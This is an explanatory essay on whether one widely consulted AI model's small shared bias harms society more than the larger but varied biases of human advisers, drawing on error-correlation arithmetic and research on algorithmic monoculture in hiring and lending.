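# One AI model's shared lean compared with the varied biases of human advisers

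## Why independent errors cancel and shared errors do not

People who have to decide something they cannot fully judge for themselves usually ask someone else, such as a doctor, a relative or a newspaper columnist. All of these advisers have biases, but the biases differ. When many people consult many advisers, some of the bias cancels out in the total because advisers push in different directions. When millions of people consult the same AI model, any bias in it pushes them all in the same direction. Researchers disagree about whether a slight bias of that kind harms a society more than the larger but more varied biases of human advisers. Much of the disagreement is about facts concerning people and models, but it also rests on arithmetic about averages that is much older than AI.

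### Two towns

In a hypothetical example, two towns of a thousand residents each are about to vote on a bypass road. Support for the road runs from 0 to 100, and a fair account of the evidence would leave an undecided resident at 50. In the first town, every resident asks a different adviser. One resident ends up at 63 after asking a brother-in-law who drives a truck, and another ends up at 41 after asking a friend whose garden backs onto the route. In the second town, all thousand residents ask the same AI model and end up at 51.

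A *lean* is a systematic tendency for answers or decisions to fall on one side of a stated neutral reference. With 50 as the reference, the brother-in-law has a lean of +13, the friend with the garden −9, and the model +1. A different reference, such as the opinion of a panel of traffic engineers, would give different numbers for the same advisers, so a figure for a lean means little without a stated reference.

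Perhaps 4 of the brother-in-law's 13 points come from an optimistic traffic forecast that every adviser in the region has read, and the other 9 come from his truck. The 4 points are *shared lean*, which many advisers (or many copies of a model) have in common and which averaging does not remove. The 9 points are *idiosyncratic lean*, which is peculiar to one adviser and tends to cancel out when many advisers are averaged.

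The model in the second town is a *large language model* (LLM), a program that a developer trains on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. The developer then trains it further on examples and feedback so that it behaves as an assistant, a stage called *post-training*. Both stages adjust one set of numerical parameters. Every copy of the model runs on that set, so all the copies share any lean the training leaves behind. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) contrasts people, who each develop slightly different biases from their own experience, with language models, which pass on the averaged, dominant biases in their training data.

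Noise is unwanted scatter between judgments that ought to agree, with no overall direction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that, in statistical terms, bias is the average of the errors and noise is their variability. *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with a shooting range. Five shooters are biased if their shots all land low and to the left, and noisy if their shots land all over the target but centre near the bullseye.

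One adviser's idiosyncratic lean can count as either, depending on where one stands. To the truck driver's relative it is a bias, and a steady one. To the town it is one shot among a thousand scattered ones. Replacing the thousand advisers with one model therefore removes noise and may put bias in its place, an exchange that Sibony acknowledged in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*: algorithms get rid of the scatter, but they may bring in a systematic bias if their makers trained them on biased human judgments. (Language models do keep some scatter, since they usually pick their words partly at random. Over a thousand conversations that scatter averages out and the lean remains.)

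### The variance of an average

How much of the first town's bias cancels depends on its advisers' *error correlation*, written ρ. It measures the tendency of two advisers to err on the same questions in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). A researcher can measure it by putting many questions to both advisers and comparing their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, do this for AI judges, language models that pick the better of two answers. The researchers mark each verdict 1 if it differs from a trusted verdict and 0 if it matches, then correlate the judges' marks.

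Let there be n advisers. Over many questions each adviser's lean averages out to zero and has a standard deviation of σ, which is roughly its typical size, and every pair of advisers has the same correlation ρ. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of their average lean comes from adding up the leans and dividing by n. The sum contains n individual variances of σ² each. It also contains a term of ρσ² for every ordered pair of different advisers, and there are n(n−1) such pairs. Dividing the number of advisers out of the sum means dividing its variance by n²:

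variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) does the same derivation for yes-or-no votes. If each voter is right with probability p, σ² becomes p(1−p).

As the number of advisers n grows, the term (1−ρ)/n, which comes from their idiosyncratic leans, shrinks towards zero. The other term, ρ, comes from the shared lean and does not depend on n, so the variance approaches σ²ρ. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also derives this limit for groups of AI agents.

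A second way to express the loss is the *effective number of advisers*: how many fully independent advisers would give an average as reliable as that of the correlated group. Independent advisers numbering m have an average with variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

This equals n when ρ is 0 and 1 when ρ is 1. As n grows without limit, it approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.1 makes any crowd equivalent to at most ten independent advisers. The idea goes back at least to Clemen and Winkler (1985), who showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be remarkably low. Among current AI systems, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*,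 found nine judges equivalent to about two independent ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that the equivalent number of independent advisers summarises lost information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

The classical result on majority votes about questions of fact is Condorcet's jury theorem. If advisers are independent and each is right more often than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) applies the theorem to people who consult several AI models. The theorem's guarantee does not hold if the advisers are not independent. Five independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time will all be wrong on about one question in 400, while five identical ones will all be wrong on three in ten. A user who sees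 only the unanimous answer cannot tell which sort of panel produced it.

But a majority can still be right when advisers share a source of error. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, proves that shared error stops the majority's error rate from falling to zero as advisers are added exactly when the shared cause can push their accuracy below chance. If a common blind spot only lowers everyone's accuracy on some questions from 80 to 60 percent, a large enough majority still gets them right. When advisers' estimates are averaged instead, any lean they all share shifts the average by the same amount.

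### A worked example

Suppose the human advisers' leans are independent and scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average lean of a thousand advisers is then typically about 10/√1,000, or 0.3 points, and that of a million is about 0.01. The model has a lean of 1 point, a tenth of what is typical for a human adviser, but it shifts the average by 1 point whether a thousand people ask it or a million. That shift is about three times the average lean of a thousand human advisers and a hundred times that of a million.

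Residents don't have to average anything for this to happen, because the vote count does it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems, describes the same benefit for one person who combines several opinions, and adds that the benefit is strongest when the opinions are uncorrelated.

The result in the example depends almost entirely on that condition. The table gives the typical size of the average lean, in points, for different correlations among the human advisers.

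| Number of advisers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 5.5 |

At a correlation of 0.1, the average cannot fall below about 3.2 points, which is 10 times the square root of 0.1, and the human town now does worse than the town with the model. Because the limit depends on the square root of the correlation, even a correlation this small leaves almost a third of a single adviser's lean in place. Spiro (2026), citing earlier work in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, puts the usual error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

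For a large population, the break-even correlation between human leans is the square of the ratio of the model's lean to the human standard deviation. Here that is (1/10)², or 0.01. The varied humans have the smaller average lean if the correlation is below this value, and the single model does if it is above. With the same human standard deviation, a model lean of 3 points would raise the break-even to 0.09, and a lean of 5 points would raise it to 0.25. Whether human biases cancel well enough to leave a smaller lean than the model's therefore depends on the model's lean, the standard deviation of human leans, and the correlation between them. An argument that addresses only one of these, usually that the model's lean is small or that human leans vary, does not settle the question.

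The figure of 3.2 points is only a typical size for the lean. If the leans follow a bell curve, a human town with a correlation of 0.1 will land within 1 point of neutral on about one question in four. At break-even, the two towns have equal squared error on average, though one may do better than the other on any given ballot.

The example also gives every adviser the same weight of one resident, but real advisers differ enormously in how many people listen to them. If a hundred of the thousand residents follow one columnist and the other nine hundred each keep a separate adviser, the columnist has a tenth of the total weight. The typical average lean then rises from 0.3 points to slightly over 1, which eliminates the human advisers' advantage over the model even though they are all fully independent of one another.

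The model's full 1-point shift assumes that everyone consults it and absorbs its entire lean. *Reach* is the share of a population that consults a given model on a given matter, and *uptake* is the fraction of the model's lean that passes into what its users think or decide. With a reach of one half and an uptake of one fifth, the town's average moves by a tenth of a point. Human advice has an uptake too, and if residents discount both kinds of adviser equally, uptake cancels out of the comparison between the towns. The shift may later grow or shrink as residents talk to one another or as AI-written text becomes training data for later models. The *amplification factor* is the final shift in average opinion divided by the one-time shift that the model directly causes.

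### What a correlation leaves out

The formula began from leans that average out to zero over many questions. Suppose instead that all thousand human advisers overrate road-building by 3 points on every question anyone asks them, and that the rest of their leans are unrelated. Their error correlation is 0, because a correlation subtracts each adviser's own average before it compares the ups and downs. By the formula they count as a thousand independent advisers, and yet the town ends up 3 points off. A constant bias common to everyone, call it β, needs a term of its own:

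expected squared lean of the average = β² + σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

This has the same shape as the equation that Kahneman gave Nesterak for error in general, bias squared plus noise squared.

Spiro's forecasting study reports directional bias in language models separately from the correlation between their errors. Three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, estimated probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Subtracting 10 points from every forecast would shift each model's average error down by 10 points but leave the correlation unchanged, as long as no forecast fell below zero.

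A low correlation between people's errors does not show that their leans cancel, since a common bias of just 1 point would leave the human town as far off as the model. Constant bias also persists across questions, while the rest of the shared lean tends to average out if the questions are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.1, the human town is typically 3.2 points off on each question, but it is too high on some and too low on others, so its average error over ten unrelated questions falls to about 1 point. A model that leans 1 point towards the same political side every time is still 1 point off after ten questions or a thousand.

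### Sums and separate verdicts

The outcomes discussed so far, such as votes, average opinion and market demand, are totals or averages over many people, so an adviser who pushes up offsets the harm of one who pushes down. In many other decisions, each error does harm that an opposite error doesn't undo. Vasant Dhar, reviewing *Noise* for the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives the example of two felons who both deserve five years in prison but get three and seven. Both sentences are wrong even though their average is exactly right. Sunstein made the same point about medicine on the University of Chicago's podcast *Big Brains*, saying that when some doctors send sick patients home and others order needless tests, the mistakes add up. Sibony and Sunstein also observe that an insurer's pricing errors don't cancel, because it loses customers when it sets premiums too high and loses money on claims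 when it sets them too low.

The comparison between the towns reverses when each verdict is used on its own. Suppose the thousand advisers are loan officers who each score one applicant. The typical applicant's score is off by 10 points in the first town and by 1 point in the second. The correlation between officers doesn't matter here, because nobody averages their scores. If a small lean is the model's only flaw, its applicants get far more accurate scores, even though the total amount lent in that town may be further from the right amount. The same set of decisions can therefore raise concerns about both individual accuracy and the total. The *Big Brains* episode cites asylum judges who admitted 5 percent and 88 percent of their applicants. Their combined total might be close to right, but that doesn't help a refugee assigned to the stricter judge.

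Correlation matters again when one person faces several decision-makers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes algorithms replacing idiosyncratic human judgment in hiring, lending and criminal justice. In a *monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms, while in a *polyculture* their algorithms differ. Critics of monoculture worry most often about *systemic exclusion*, in which every, or nearly every, decision-maker a person applies to rejects them.

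Suppose a thousand creditworthy people each apply to three lenders. If human officers wrongly refuse one in ten, independently of one another, they make about 300 wrong refusals, but only about one applicant is refused by all three lenders. If the lenders share a program that wrongly refuses one in a hundred, it makes only about 30 wrong refusals, but they all fall on the same ten people, who can't get a loan from any of the three.

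## The case that one shared model is worse than many biased people

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms that adopt the same, more accurate algorithm can make worse hires between them than if each had relied on its own, less accurate judgment. So even if the lenders' shared program is more accurate than each lender's own judgment, it may not produce better decisions overall that could justify shutting out the ten people.

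### Two firms hiring in turn

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms hire in a random order, each choosing the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available. Before it knows its place in the order, each firm decides whether to rank candidates using its own evaluators, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that gives every customer the same list.

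Suppose three candidates, Ana, Ben and Carla, are worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard description of noisy rankings in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a constant factor. Let the factor be 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. Each human then ranks Ana first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm 60 percent. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

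| The firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluators | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore choose it and get 61.9 each, though they would have got 62.1 each by keeping their own evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer once all the drivers have adjusted their routes.

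The switch raises the average value of the first firm's hire from 71.4 to 73.9, but lowers the second firm's from 52.7 to 50.0. The second firm does worse partly because a rival with a better ranking leaves worse candidates behind. This alone lowers the value of its hire to 51.3, even if it keeps its own evaluators.

The rest of the drop comes from using the same list twice. Suppose the first firm hires Ben by mistake. A list that wrongly puts Ben above Ana is more likely than usual to put her below Carla as well, so Ana is the next name on it only 69 percent of the time. Fresh human evaluators would prefer Ana to Carla 76 percent of the time, although they are less accurate in general. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a hiring committee with two posts, which can either take the top two names from one list or hire the first and rank the remaining candidates afresh the next day.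 In many models of ranking, the fresh ranking leads to a better second hire on average.

Their theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on each list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first is less accurate. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total.

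The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the human evaluators. If a firm's rival uses the algorithm, the firm does better with its own evaluators, because their errors are independent of the algorithm's. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm would do equally well with either. If both firms use the algorithm at that point, each does only as well as it would with human evaluators against a rival using the algorithm, which is worse than if both used human evaluators. With a slightly more accurate algorithm, adopting it is the better choice for each firm, but both are still worse off than if neither had adopted it.

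This can happen even if the algorithm has no consistent lean, as long as both firms make the same random errors. But the loss can be very small. In the example it is about 0.2 percent, and it appears only if the algorithm puts Ana first between about 59.3 and 60.5 percent of the time. Below that range, the firms would not both use the algorithm, and above it, sharing the algorithm would leave both better off. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4 percent in one case with two firms, and in another, with three firms, an average hire worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also construct cases in which the total value of the hires is negative, and point to another standard ranking model in which sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves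 open how much harm monoculture does in other models of it. The theorem shows that an algorithm that is more accurate for each firm is not necessarily better for all of them, but it does not show that the difference is usually large.

### One rule across a whole sector

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the value of the hires to the firms. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman focus on the applicants who get no offer. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they ask whether an employer wrongs people by rejecting them for an arbitrary reason, such as the colour of their shoelaces. They call a rule arbitrary if it serves the decision-maker's own goals badly. A borrower who complained about such a rule would in effect be claiming that the lender had a duty to pursue its profits more efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty. They make exceptions when something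 else is wrong with the decision, such as racial discrimination or a broken promise about the criteria.

Creel and Hellman judge an arbitrary rule differently when it governs a whole sector. An applicant rejected by one eccentric employer can apply to the next. If all the employers screen with the same program, an applicant it rejects loses a whole range of opportunities. Creel and Hellman argue that an exclusion this broad needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule cannot provide. Even a rule that serves the employers' profits may not be justified. They therefore object more to the uniformity of the decisions than to their arbitrariness.

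Machine learning programs can easily pick up arbitrary rules from accidents in their training data. One system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, which the scanner in the ambulance stamped on its images. Creel and Hellman imagine a lending program whose training data happens to include a few graduates of Williams College, all of whom defaulted. Every lender using that program might turn down Williams graduates. The program could pass the usual tests of fairness between races or sexes and still misjudge the same individuals every time. Competition between vendors may not help if they all train on the same few datasets.

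One proposed remedy is to vary the decisions deliberately. Several models often have the same overall accuracy but make mistakes about different people. One might wrongly reject Juan, a qualified applicant, while another wrongly rejects Alice. A firm that picks between the two models at random for each decision loses little or no accuracy and gives both applicants a chance. If five employers all used the model that rejects Juan, all five would reject him. If each picked a model at random independently, the chance of all five rejecting him would be 1 in 32.

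The mathematician Cathy O'Neil had made a broader argument about scale several years earlier in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016). She identifies opacity, scale and damage as the marks of a harmful model, and writes that scale turns such models "from local nuisances into tsunami forces". She contrasts them with the informal model she uses to plan her family's meals, which is full of her own opinions but harmless, largely because nobody will ever impose it on millions of people. A credit model that many institutions share can affect whether someone gets an apartment, a job or a car.

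O'Neil adds that such a model can produce the evidence that seems to confirm it. Some employers reject applicants with poor credit scores because they assume that people who pay their bills late make bad workers. Without a job, those applicants fall further behind on their bills, and their scores drop again. Since the employers never hire them, they don't find out how many would have been good workers.

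One of Cathy O'Neil's cases also shows why it helps to have another decision-maker to turn to. In 2011 the school district of Washington, D.C., fired Sarah Wysocki, a teacher with excellent reviews, because of a low score from a statistical model of her pupils' test results. Within days she had a job in a northern Virginia district that did not fire teachers over such scores, and where her principal's recommendation could help her. The recommendation might have helped much less if every district had relied on the same model. SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On (with Dr. Cathy O'Neil)* introduces her current view in similar terms: secrecy, a lack of accountability and people's inability to opt out make an algorithm terrifying.

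### Measuring joint failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned the worry about exclusion into something that researchers can measure. They call it *outcome homogenization*: the extent to which the same people, or the same groups, get a bad outcome from every decision-maker they deal with. For individuals, the measure is

homogenization = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates

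Independent errors would produce a value of 1. In the lending example, the three human officers score 0.001/0.1³ = 1, while the lenders with the shared program score 0.01/0.01³ = 10,000. The ratio separates joint failure from ordinary inaccuracy, but it can be huge even when joint failure affects very few people.

Homogenization can also come from separate programs. Bommasani and colleagues hypothesize that decision-makers will fail the same people more often if their systems share parts, such as training data or an underlying model. They call this the *component-sharing hypothesis*, and they first tested the effect of sharing training data. Using records of German loans and US census responses, they trained small sets of models to predict different things about the same people, such as having a job or having health insurance. Sometimes all the models in a set learned from one sample of people,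 and sometimes each learned from a separate sample of the same population.

The models that shared a sample generally failed the same people more often, though not in every comparison. Their error rates were almost identical to those of the other models, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. In the census data, joint failures showed up much more clearly for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could miss them.

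The results for shared models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, a large image model that developers can use for many tasks, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The hypothesis predicts that these adaptations will fail together more than models trained from scratch, but the models trained from scratch failed together most. The researchers suspect that these models had learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, their only training data. Among the adaptations of CLIP, the method that left the shared parameters unchanged led to more joint failure than the one that changed them all, as the hypothesis predicts. A shared component can therefore add to homogenization, but the amount depends heavily on how each developer adapts it.

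Those were laboratory models, but *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its evidence dates from 2020 to 2022 and concerns programs that classify faces, speech and the sentiment of texts, not today's language models. On each of eleven datasets, the three competing systems all failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the systems failed on 22, 26 and 47 percent of the recordings. If their errors were independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9 percent.

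Improvements to the systems did little to fix the errors they shared. When one system improved from one year to the next, on average only 10 percent of its gains were on items that both its competitors got wrong, although these items made up 27 percent of the errors it could have fixed. On one dataset, Amazon's system for judging the sentiment of reviews corrected 78 errors that all three systems had made, but introduced 78 new ones.

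Some items are harder than others, however, and three systems that have nothing in common can all get a blurred photograph wrong. Toups and colleagues found that disagreement among human labellers predicted some of the joint failures. Difficulty could explain all of them only if about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. The researchers expect that shared components are part of the explanation, but they could not test this because the companies disclose so little about how they build their systems. The cause makes no difference to a person whom every system fails, but the claim that monoculture is to blame depends on it.

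Toups and colleagues also compared two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. Both pairs erred together more often than chance would predict, the dermatologists more so than the models. But the models' joint failures were concentrated among patients with the darkest skin, where they were 8.2 percentage points above the rate expected if their errors were independent, compared with 1.5 points below it for the lightest skin. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Two doctors are too few to generalize from, but the result is a reason not to assume that human errors are independent.

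### What the argument has to assume

These arguments were mostly about hiring and lending. Extending them to an AI model that millions of people consult takes four premises:

1. **Human biases differ.** They must differ enough for much of the bias to cancel in a total, or for someone whom one decision-maker rejects to find another who is more welcoming. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of large US employers in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. Measurements of how far people's errors correlate, and of which biases most people share, bear on this premise.
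2. **Models' biases do not differ.** This is true by construction for copies of one model. For models from different companies, the relevant evidence comes from putting the same questions to many of them and comparing their errors and leans.
3. **People act on these biases.** Experiments that record users' opinions or decisions with and without a model's advice measure this directly. In hiring, it depends on whether employers let a program's rejections stand, and data from the screening company pymetrics shows what happens to people who apply to several of its clients.
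4. **Nothing downstream corrects them.** Other people, rival sources or the developer might cancel the lean before it changes an outcome. Studies of conversation between users, of models trained on AI-written text and of attempts to detect and remove leans all bear on this.

Some versions of the argument need more of the premises than others. Creel and Hellman need only the part of the first premise about finding someone more welcoming, because a person whom every lender's program rejects is shut out whether or not human biases would have cancelled across the population. Hedden and Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 theorem, doubt that monoculture makes such systemic exclusion more likely. An argument about votes or public opinion needs human biases to cancel in the total. It also needs the model's lean, after uptake and any later correction, to be larger than the average human lean.

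## The case that a shared model is no worse than many different ones

Hedden and Raghavan's first doubt about systemic exclusion concerns the number of places available. In the earlier lending example, separate human officers left nine fewer people without a loan than the shared program did. That can happen if lenders approve everyone who meets a fixed standard, but not if they have a fixed number of loans to make. Employers have a roughly fixed number of jobs to fill, and colleges a fixed number of seats, so if a shared program turns one applicant away, the place goes to someone else.

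### The same number go without

Hedden and Raghavan model hiring done entirely by algorithms, where each firm hires the top remaining candidate on its ranking. They choose this extreme case because, if it is fairly harmless, milder forms of monoculture probably are too.

Rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all of them here, because the runner-up on a shared list gets the next job. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla apply to two firms with one job each, and every order of the three names is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, there are six possible orders, and Carla is last, and so jobless, in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs, and Carla goes without a job in two situations:

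- The first firm hires Ana (2 of its 6 orders) and the second ranks Ben above Carla (3 of its 6 orders), which makes 6 pairs.
- The first firm hires Ben and the second ranks Ana above Carla, which makes another 6.

That is 12 of the 36 cases, which is again one third. A shared ranking shuts Carla out only if it puts her last, whereas separate rankings can shut her out even if both put her second.

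Once the rankings are better than random, shared and separate rankings differ in how often they exclude each candidate. If every ranking is as accurate as the human evaluators were in the earlier version of this example, Ana, the best candidate, is jobless 14 percent of the time with a shared ranking and 12 percent with separate ones. Carla, the worst, is jobless 57 percent of the time with a shared ranking and 60 percent with separate ones.

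*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) makes the point about fixed totals with a model of a market with many firms and applicants. Each firm makes an offer to everyone whose estimated value exceeds a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. When firms make independent estimates, each applicant has many chances to be overrated, so firms need a high cutoff to avoid hiring too many people. When firms share one estimate, the cutoff is lower and the same number of people are hired.

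One of their simulated markets has 1,000 applicants for 500 jobs at 25 firms. The applicants' true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each estimate can miss by up to 0.5 in either direction. The cutoff then works out at 0.5 for a shared estimate and about 0.96 for separate ones, which gives applicants these chances:

| True value | Any job, shared estimate | Any job, separate estimates | First-choice job, shared estimate | First-choice job, separate estimates |
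|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 60% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | 90% | 44% |

If no firm is more popular than another, an applicant who clears the cutoff on a shared estimate gets an offer from every firm, so everyone hired goes to their first choice. Under monoculture, the applicant at 0.6 has a much better chance of a favourite job but a much worse chance of any job. On average, the people hired under monoculture get jobs they like more, but monoculture is more likely to exclude people whom the firms would have hired with perfect information. Peng and Garg add that their results do not address the worry that monoculture could spread a racial or socioeconomic bias.

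In practice, a shared algorithm can reduce the total number of people hired. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, find that firms using the same algorithm try to interview the same applicants unless they know how much competition there is for each one. Some jobs may then go unfilled.

Creel raises a different objection in a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. Many programs only decide which applications a recruiter will read, and if all firms share one, the same applications go unread everywhere. Creel thinks those applicants never had a chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that having an application read is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement. Their argument concerns idealised markets, while *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani,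 Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 3 million actual applicants.

### Groups, chances and repeated rejection

Even if the number of jobless people is fixed, it matters whether they all belong to one race or sex. Imagine 100 candidates, 90 firms with one job each, and a social group with ten members. If nothing is known about the algorithms, any ten people are as likely as any other ten to end up without jobs, whether or not the firms share a ranking. Under monoculture, the whole group goes without jobs only if the shared algorithm ranks all ten at the bottom. Ninety different algorithms seem much less likely to all do that, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that they don't have to agree on the bottom ten to exclude them, just as both firms could rank Carla second and neither hire her.

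Hedden and Raghavan concede that the result changes if every available algorithm is known to have an extreme bias against some group and ranks all its members last. Monoculture is then certain to exclude a group, while polyculture may not. If no algorithm has such a bias, monoculture cannot exclude a whole group, but polyculture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. They regard none of these assumptions as obviously the most realistic. Their concession also assumes that the algorithms are biased against different groups. If all of them rank the same ten people last, using 90 algorithms does not protect those people.

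Hedden and Raghavan argue that polyculture need not be fairer just because it gives more people at least some chance. They say this holds even on the philosopher John Broome's view that people with unequal claims to a good should get chances in proportion to their claims. If two candidates ought to have chances of 90 and 10 percent, giving the first the job for certain is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin.

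Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture would reject the same people year after year. Suppose two firms have one job each, and one ranks the candidates Ana, Ben, Carla while the other ranks them Carla, Ben, Ana. Ana and Carla get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ana and Carla get the jobs again and Ben is still unemployed. If the firms shared a ranking, the person left out would change whenever last place did. The example shows that polyculture can be rigid, but not that it usually is. A shared algorithm that relied on fixed facts about people could also exclude the same ones indefinitely, though Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to respond to new qualifications and recent performance.

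### Effort and gaming

An applicant who gets the same score everywhere can't improve on it at a second interview, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that a sensible shared algorithm would still reward things people can change, such as their education. They also doubt that all the effort rewarded under polyculture, where firms use different algorithms, deserves reward. In Peng and Garg's model, submitting more applications improves an applicant's chances only if firms make separate estimates, because each application is then another chance at a high estimate. That favours people who can afford the fees. In American college admissions in 2021–22, applicants who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

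A single algorithm also gives everyone the same target to game, meaning that they raise their score without getting better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan cite a 2020 model by Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg in which gaming raises one score a lot, while real improvement raises every score a little. Polyculture does not necessarily favour real improvement, because an applicant facing many algorithms can still pick one firm and game its test. A shared algorithm that averages many different tests could make real improvement the better investment. Hedden and Raghavan find no general advantage for either system in discouraging gaming.

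### What separate judgments add

Hedden and Raghavan do accept the objection that independent firms have more information between them than a single algorithm provides, if that algorithm is no better than each of theirs. In the table above, when firms used separate estimates, almost everyone with a true value of 0.6 got a job and nobody at 0.4 did, although each estimate could be off by 0.5. An applicant needs only one estimate above the cutoff, so the outcome depends on the highest one. Suppose Alice is better than Bob, but a single estimate puts Bob ahead a quarter of the time. With enough estimates of each, Bob's highest almost never beats Alice's.

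Peng and Garg prove that, as the number of firms grows, the probability that the market hires only the best applicants approaches 1, even if each firm's own estimate is much noisier than the shared one. But the proof requires very large errors to be rare enough, as they are when errors follow a bell curve. If estimates are occasionally wildly wrong, the highest estimate reflects luck more than ability. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later result by Peng and Garg that, with such errors, adding firms eventually gives good and bad applicants the same chance of being hired.

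The theorem also assumes that the firms' errors are independent. Real recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. The more the errors overlap, the smaller the advantage of polyculture. The argument against monoculture therefore relies on the same assumption of independence as the claim that human advisers' leans cancel out.

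Hedden and Raghavan also expect firms to look for better information when a shared algorithm serves them badly. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* proves that, when firms choose freely in its model, the total value of their hires is at least half the best achievable total. Hedden and Raghavan take this to mean that the harm can only be modest. A guarantee of half is weak by itself, but it covers the worst case, and the loss can be much smaller.

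Hedden and Raghavan consider failure to explore perhaps the most compelling objection. If the first few recruiters scroll past a good candidate, a hiring platform may stop showing that person to anyone, and nobody discovers the mistake. They study this with two options of unknown quality. People arrive one at a time and pick the option with the better record so far. Under monoculture everyone sees the same record, while under polyculture several groups keep separate ones. Early bad luck can make people abandon the better option for good.

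Suppose that, given the evidence everyone starts with, a group has a one in ten chance of settling on the worse option. Three groups with separate records then have a one in a thousand chance of all doing so. If even one group keeps choosing the better option, an observer who pools the records will eventually see that it is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is more likely than polyculture to leave this observer wrong about which option is better.

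Hiring forces some exploration, because two firms cannot hire the same person at once. Even so, in simulations with 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, separate algorithms did better than an ordinary shared one for every number of firms tried. Hedden and Raghavan think real platforms reduce the problem by experimenting with their results, as Google and Netflix do. Users who have unusual tastes or ignore recommendations also reduce it.

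### Packaging many algorithms into one

The answer to both information problems is an *ensemble*, a single algorithm that combines the outputs of many. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates whose values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and gave each firm estimates of those values with errors half that size. They compared separate estimates, one ordinary shared estimate, and an ensemble that averaged all the firms' estimates. The ensemble produced the best hires, with the separate estimates close behind and the ordinary shared estimate further back. The ensemble uses all the estimates in every decision, while separate firms use only one at a time.

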